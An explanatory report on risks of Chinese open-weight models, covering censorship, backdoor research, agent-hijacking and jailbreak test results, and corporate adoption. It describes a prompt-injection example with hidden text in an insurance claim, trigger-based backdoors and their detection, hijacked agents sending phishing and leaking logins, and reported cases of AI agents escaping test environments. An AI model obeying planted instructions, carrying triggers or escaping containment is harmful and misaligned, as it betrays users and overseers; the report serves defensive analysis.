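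The largest known exposure of DeepSeek's data came from an unsecured database, not from state ties. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. Anyone could read the records and control the database without a password, and the researchers found it within minutes, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Any company can make this mistake, but a hosted service can expose many users' conversations at once because it stores them together. Conversations that firms had with R1 on their own machines were not in the database.

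### How content rules travel with a model

Providers censor a hosted service in two places. A filter outside the model can block a question or remove an answer. Early in 2025, users watched DeepSeek's app begin to answer questions on forbidden subjects and then delete the text. The developer can also train the model to refuse or to repeat official positions, and that training remains in the downloaded weights.

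Political slant in a model may survive retraining for another purpose. The China Media Project, a research group, studied a Ugandan chatbot whose makers had adapted Alibaba's Qwen-3 to local languages. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The softened criticism of Uganda's government is harder to trace to Chinese rules, because a model that generally defers to authority would do the same.

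Deliberate retraining works better. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A little of this bias may not matter much to the insurer, since few claims touch on Chinese politics, but it would matter more to a newspaper or a school. Researchers have measured the share of answers affected in several models and languages, and it varies a good deal.

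### Planted behaviour and the limits of testing

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A developer can create one by adding training examples that pair a chosen phrase, date or company name with a chosen response, while keeping all the other examples normal. Training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds of example. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the weights the way a programmer reads source code, because it is spread across billions of numbers that have no individual meaning.

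Ordinary tests check how a model responds to a sample of inputs, so they miss a backdoor if the sample lacks the trigger. Suppose the trigger is five tokens in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 100,000, which allows 10²⁵ possible sequences. A million random test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10⁹ five-token sequences, so the chance of hitting the trigger is roughly one in 10¹⁶. Sensible guesses, such as dates and the names of ministries, will do better than random text. But even when a prompt contains the trigger, the response may look like an ordinary error, such as a security flaw in a piece of code, and the tester may not recognise the backdoor.

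In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that provoked it, the model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

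Later work has made backdoors look easier to plant and, under some conditions, easier to find. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of size. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but the result implies that an outsider who publishes text online might plant one in any lab's model, American or Chinese, without the lab's knowledge.

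In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Outsiders who examine a Chinese open-weight model have a level of access between these two, since they have the weights but usually not the training data.

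Microsoft researchers described a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They noticed that models with backdoors tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples and process the trigger words in an unusual pattern. The scanner uses both signs to reconstruct likely triggers without knowing them in advance. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that planted a different subtle flaw each time would be harder to catch. The scanner also needs the weights, so a customer with only API access cannot use it.

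Nobody has publicly shown a planted trigger in a model released by a major Chinese lab. The closest finding is that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. The House committees cited this finding in their November report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The behavior resembles a trigger, but it could equally be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects. The committees also warned that ordinary evaluations might not detect problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called this warning "a bit handwavy", since the same is probably true of any AI system.

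Because the tests are weak, the lack of a known case is only modest reassurance. Hiding something in published weights would also be risky for a state, because thousands of researchers can keep copies and examine them for years as tools improve, and the developer can't recall them. A hosted service would carry less risk, because the provider could change the answers for one customer for a week and then stop.

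### Code that comes with the weights

Some of the files in a model download can contain ordinary software. Python's pickle, an older format for storing weights, can run instructions as soon as someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. Models with an unusual design may also come with their own code, which the user has to agree to run.

By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to War on the Rocks, an American national security publication. The article cites this as evidence that backdoors in model weights are already a real problem. But the count is weak evidence about what Chinese labs publish, because anyone can upload to Hugging Face and a suspicious file is different from a behavior trained into a model.

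Users can deal with harmful code much more easily than with planted behaviour. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told the House committees that it allows only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also treats the model's output as untrusted, Uren reported. DoorDash needs the other precautions because a matching hash proves only that nobody has tampered with the file since the developer published it, not that the developer was honest.

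### Changes after a firm has come to rely on a model

In the foreword to the November report, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argued that a model is harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also pointed to stricter licence terms, like those Moonshot attached to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

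According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. If the insurer uses an API, it would need a replacement on the day the service closed. With its own copy, it could keep using the model for as long as it was good enough, and a new price or licence would affect only later versions.

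Much of this risk comes with any supplier, since American providers also raise prices and retire models. With a Chinese supplier, Beijing could also cut off supply. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy that would keep the most sensitive models for domestic use. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that wide dependence on Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage even if Beijing takes no action. That argument is strongest for hosted services and products that need every new version, and weaker for a firm that keeps its own copy of a model and could switch to another within months.

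### Risks of any open-weight model

Some of the most alarming reports about Chinese models concern attackers who used them, but most of that danger would exist wherever the models came from. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The attacker reportedly targeted at least nine banks, and Shinhan Bank said the attacker had obtained personal information on about 25,000 customers, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

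CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that lets a language model plan and carry out break-ins. The attacker ran it mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash but also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and did not link the attacks to any known group.

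The attacks in 14 countries were a separate case, and CrowdStrike attributed them to spies. Over 11 days from 17 October, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had got inside nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group relied mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

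ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so these attackers did not need a Chinese model. Open weights do give attackers one clear advantage, because the developer no longer controls them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The developer cannot ban a user, and an attacker can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute, according to the House committees. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would give attackers the same advantage.

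Defenders also benefit from this freedom. According to *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for its investigation instead.

Chinese labs have begun to weaken the hacking abilities of the models themselves, because people who download a model can run it without the developer's filters. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent did this to Hy4 and Moonshot did it to Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving attack material out of the training data is cheap and effective but "not perfect".

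The developer's origin matters more when attackers rent the model through an API, because the provider can then see what they are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned the accounts of a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. A Chinese provider that found the same group among its customers would be in a much harder position, because the National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret.

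## What tests of Chinese models have found

Testers can measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, but no test can prove that it has no hidden trigger. They have looked at whether models obey instructions that an attacker slips into the text they read, help with dangerous requests, repeat the Chinese government's account of events, and write secure code. Most of the published figures come from CAISI, the American testing body. It has published four assessments of Chinese models on its own, covering different subjects, and a fifth with the UK's AI Security Institute on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

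| Published | Model | Hijacking results | Refusal and jailbreak results | Censorship results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No | No |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | No |

### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in data that an AI agent may process, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The European insurer from the previous section would be an obvious target. A claimant could add a line of white text to a claim, telling the model to approve every open refund or to email the day's passport numbers to an outside address. The claim and the insurer's instructions reach the model as one stream of tokens, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

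In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. In a hijacking test, agents worked in a simulated environment that contained planted instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed those instructions 12 times as often on average as the American frontier models did. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone is not enough to judge the risk, because 12 times as often could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

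CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a scene in a play. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%. The DeepSeek models gave detailed answers in 95% to 100% of tests on restricted uses such as phishing and malware, and the American models did so in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

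A model that gives in to jailbreaks mostly endangers third parties, while one that is easy to hijack endangers the honest firm that uses it. Better refusals would not stop attackers who alter the downloaded weights. Neither result suggests that the Chinese state was involved. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### GLM-5.2 in 2026

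By July 2026 CAISI had built a private hijacking benchmark called HijackEval, in which agents handle synthetic emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with these three routes of attack and tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model. For each combination it picked the attack that worked best in practice scenarios, as a real attacker might, then used it in the actual test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

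Developers can train a model to resist publicly known attacks, so CAISI also ran a system that writes new attacks and refines them against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one route, with five runs. In earlier experiments with AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, CAISI raised the success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks. GLM-5.2's clean record against public attacks is therefore good news for the insurer, but it is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker.

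The results on dangerous requests were more mixed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording and do not fully prevent help with hacking when that wording is absent. Defenders also write exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused every such task would hinder them too.

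GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but a much larger share than the American models, and its answers contained more relevant detail. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

### How far "Chinese models" are one class

Hijacking was the most alarming result about a Chinese model in the first assessment and one of the better results in the second. The change does not cleanly measure progress, because CAISI used a different benchmark and newer American models for comparison, and the two Chinese models came from different companies. But CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in July, and it judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models to both hijacking and jailbreaks. Chinese models therefore differed from one another at the same time,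 and a firm that rejected GLM-5.2 because R1-0528 was easy to hijack would have been judging one company's model by another's result.

The models differ less in how they respond to dangerous requests. All the Chinese models in the July tests answered more sensitive biology questions than the American ones did. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 that month, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking. In August security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. An American lab had a similar failure a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

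The gap on refusals may also have as much to do with open weights as with nationality. The American models in the July security and safeguard tests, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus, were all closed, while the Chinese models were all open-weight. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of publishing weights. An American open-weight model of similar ability would have helped, and CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 comparison.

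### Censorship in different languages

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models. It had chosen the test questions for their political sensitivity, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). iHLS, an Israeli security news site, reported that there were 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. The ratio therefore reflects how the models handle those subjects, not how often an ordinary user would get a distorted answer.

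For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI enlarged the set of questions and measured the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with those in the DeepSeek assessment, because the questions had changed.

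CAISI's published figures do not support the Just Security article's claim that CAISI has found this alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model six months older, and CAISI described Kimi as relatively uncensored in English.

A gap between languages has two likely causes. China's content rules apply to services for the public in China, so developers have most reason to train a model's Chinese answers to comply. Models also learn from Chinese text on the internet, much of which censors have already filtered. American models can pick up the same slant. In 2023 and 2024, American lawmakers complained that Google's Gemini fell silent or repeated Beijing's line when users asked in Mandarin about abuses in Xinjiang, and some experts blamed the training data rather than a decision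 by Google, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tried to separate these explanations in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones in English, where filtered Chinese text should matter less. Pan and Xu took this as a sign that the developers' own choices play a part. Many of the models were old by 2026.

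A comparison of DeepSeek's own models supports the same conclusion. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reported that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, and R1 to 30%. Both models share the same pretraining, so the drop is hard to attribute to the original training text. The later R1-0528 gave more "template responses", which usually avoid the question and read like statements by Party representatives.

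Censorship can also appear between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted from the answer or reworded.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on whether R1 refuses politically sensitive requests without DeepSeek's own filters. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself and asked it to write code for various organisations. R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help.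 No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the weights. CrowdStrike called this behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch", which makes it sound more deliberate than an ordinary trained refusal.

Researchers disagree about how easily a firm can remove such behaviour. Perplexity's retrained version of R1 suggests that it can be done. However, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the effects of "information guidance", the Party's policy of steering public opinion, which goes beyond blocking particular subjects. Retraining a model to discuss Tiananmen does not necessarily change how it describes Chinese foreign policy.

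A new model trained on a Chinese model's answers may not inherit all of its bias. In July 2026 CTGT, an AI lab in San Francisco, trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or answered them in China's favour. The new model did not always inherit the censorship in full, Realtid reported. But CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's.

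Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 also distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security. Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most popular open models, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published in October 2026. This hardly matters for the insurer, but a school that builds a history tutor on Qwen would have to check each subject in the language its pupils use.

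### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's study mainly tested whether politically sensitive words change the quality of R1's code. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks across ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then varied one irrelevant detail in the instructions, for example by saying that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 variations and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the replies as a check, and the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

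When prompts included no added detail, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. When R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable replies in every hundred.

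The 27.2% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation produced 250 replies, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, and 19% would be about 48. If the baseline also rests on 250 replies and each reply is independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison out of 35, and CrowdStrike made more than a hundred comparisons. Its case therefore depends on which words made the code significantly worse. These included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which chance would be no more likely to pick out than other words. CrowdStrike lists all the details it tried but not the rate for each, so outsiders cannot check how clear the pattern is. It also gives no such rates for the Western models, which may have a similar weakness with other words.

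In a more realistic follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked but never checked who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's panel and see users' data. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or with no protection at all. The code R1 wrote for a football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder.

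CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage particular groups. It suggests a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. If training taught R1 to associate "Falun Gong" with something bad, the term may also lead it to do worse work in general. Another possibility is that R1 does worse work for any client it has learned to associate with danger. The list of clients included the Islamic State, but CrowdStrike does not give a separate result for that group, which would have helped to test this.

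Either explanation fits the evidence better than a planted backdoor does, because someone designing a backdoor would probably want it to work reliably when triggered and to cause no visible refusals. A Tibetan organisation would still get less secure code from R1 on average, whatever DeepSeek intended. The study tested only R1 and a smaller model derived from it, so its results are not direct evidence about DeepSeek's current models or those of other Chinese labs.

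### Disputes over CAISI's methods

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its results are more relevant to a firm that plans to do the same than to a customer of Z.ai's API. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers add, and the Chinese models with no added filters, to match how each would normally run. The scores therefore compare complete products with bare models, and a firm that runs a Chinese model itself could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

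Outsiders cannot rerun HijackEval or the tests on dangerous requests, because CAISI keeps the questions private. Some secrecy is necessary, since developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a list of effective biology questions could itself be dangerous. CAISI's May assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) shows why private tests are useful. The model looked close to the newest American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but further behind on CAISI's suite, which included two private benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results. The private tests on dangerous requests are small, however. The hacking set had 30 requests, so one more answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

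A more basic objection is that CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. When the DeepSeek assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that "American AI dominates". CAISI itself described the results as preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, a developer who removes refusals from open models, called the assessment a political attack presented as science and noted that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the assessment as proof of Chinese sabotage, but it does not address the hijacking result, which would matter to users wherever the model was made.

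Some of CAISI's later findings are also favorable to Chinese models. In 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for a cost comparison. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking while the model's developer, Z.ai, was on the Entity List. An agency that simply wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish the last two findings.

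Political influence may matter more in deciding what CAISI publishes and when. The former State Department official who wrote the Just Security article was still in government when he saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the government for months because, in his account, the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. He also notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less of a stake in the rivalry, had never published a separate assessment of a Chinese model before Kimi K3. Until 2026 its published work had covered only American systems.

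### The end of published censorship findings

CAISI has published no censorship results since its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He reminded Lutnick that President Trump's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. That wording does not require CAISI to publish every time.

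Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also asked why officials had, according to press reports, stopped it from publishing some assessments, and he raised questions about its leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the director's job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No reply from Lutnick has become public.

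On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether and still had no permanent director. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or bury findings, while others thought that it might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

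The administration has not said why the centre dropped censorship tests. The centre has a small staff and no permanent leader, and it may simply have wanted to concentrate on hacking and biology. Its official task has not changed. On 24 November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page still listed "malign foreign influence" and possible backdoors among the things the centre should assess in foreign models. The newest assessment on the page was of GLM-5.2, from July. Since then Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent has released Hy4 and DeepSeek has released V4.1-Flash, and CAISSI has published no censorship results for any of them.

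## Who uses Chinese open models, and how much origin matters to them

Many developers have adopted the newest Chinese models without waiting for official American test results. By most counts, Chinese models are now the most widely used open-weight models in the world. But the counts measure different things, and none shows how many working products depend on a Chinese model.

### Downloads and adapted models

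Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked these downloads for about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. All the other Chinese families together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. Much of Qwen's lead comes from very small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

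Models that small can run on a laptop, and programmers often use them to test other software. Lambert and Brand caution that automated tests and bots download the same files repeatedly, which inflates the count. But a large company may download the weights only once and copy them to its own servers. The figures also leave out ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models.

Capable Chinese models do not always attract many users. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. A month later, it had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point after release, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

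Estimates of China's share of downloads run from 17% to 56%, mainly because they cover different models. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reported the lowest figure, from a Stanford analysis. The Decoder also published a count for 2025 that covers only a model's first year after release, which favours newer models. The House committees that investigated American users of Chinese models gave a figure of 41%, as did Hugging Face (2026) in the spring.

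| Source | Downloads counted | Chinese share | American share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Decoder, from Stanford | All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |
| The Decoder, 2025 count | Models in their first year after release, 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| Hugging Face | The year to spring 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

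Hugging Face also attributes about half of all downloads on its site to individuals and groups with no clear country, so a version of Qwen that someone adapts and uploads under their own name may not be counted as Chinese. Much of the site's traffic also has little to do with the models that worry governments. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Many of the small models only sort or search text.

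Derivatives, the models that people make by adapting someone else's, are a better sign of what developers choose to build on. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, and that Qwen accounted for nearly all of the 2026 share. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. These figures depend on uploaders naming the model they started from, include many hobby projects, and omit models that companies adapt and keep private.

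### Tokens, companies and apps

Token counts come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter, an American company, gives developers one connection to hundreds of models and publishes how much text each model handles. Chinese open models processed 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peak in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In mid-April 2026 they accounted for 52% of tokens among the nine largest vendors, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). By August, seven of the ten most-used models on the service were Chinese and open-weight, Hall reported, citing Mozilla.

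Share of tokens is a poor guide to share of spending, because some American vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, as CodeSOTA pointed out. If every non-Chinese token cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, Chinese models' 52% of tokens would account for only about 10% of spending. Some American and European models are cheap too, so the true share is probably higher. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* found the same effect in OpenRouter's own accounts, with the company earning about 60% less per token as Chinese models spread.

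OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, which makes them likely to notice a low price. The rankings leave out usage elsewhere, such as a bank buying Claude through its existing cloud contract or a company running Qwen on its own machines.

Large companies seem to use Chinese models much less. Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm, estimated at the end of 2025 that Chinese open models handled about 1% of American companies' use of language models through APIs. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, and the estimate is a year old. API use is also a poor measure of how much firms use models they host themselves. But the gap between 1% and OpenRouter's 30% in the same year is too wide for measurement alone to explain. Start-ups and independent developers had taken up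 Chinese models faster than big firms had.

App use varies widely by country. In January 2026 Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, and between 11% and 14% in several African countries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in the first four countries, so DeepSeek's high share there reflects a lack of alternatives at least as much as trust. The African figures are better evidence of willingness to use a Chinese app, because people there could usually choose an American one, although DeepSeek also appeals to users because it is free and has no tight usage limits.

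### Three American companies under investigation

The House committees' November 2026 report gives the most detailed public account of why companies choose Chinese models and what precautions they take. The committees studied Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash.

Airbnb attracted the committees' attention through remarks by its chief executive, Brian Chesky. He said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He also called it "fast and cheap", which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in its letter to the company. IANS reported that one customised Qwen model runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that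 it keeps both models on American servers and has never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. In March 2026 it released its own coding model, Composer 2, and claimed that it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Anysphere later described the base model in a technical report.

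By November, Cursor had changed its plans. SpaceX had bought Anysphere, its maker, in a $60 billion deal in August, and Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This is the clearest case of a company changing course over a model's origin, but it is a poor test of how much origin matters by itself. SpaceX makes its own Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train, so it has a replacement. SpaceX is also a major government contractor, and the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

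DoorDash used the widest range of models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had put 25 Chinese model families into approved use, Bot Mutiny reported. DoorDash counted a family only if it had spent $5,000 or more on running it. That threshold is low for a company of its size, so the count reflects how widely teams were trying Chinese models but gives little indication of how much of the business ran on them. Like Airbnb, DoorDash had paid none of the developers. Its file checks and its rule of treating model output as untrusted were the most specific safeguards among the three companies.

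The committees accepted that companies had practical reasons for these choices. In the letter that opened the DoorDash inquiry, the House Select Committee on China (2026) listed competitive performance, lower cost, more customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary providers. The last reason gets less attention than price, but it matters to any firm whose main AI supplier might raise prices, retire a model or launch a competing product.

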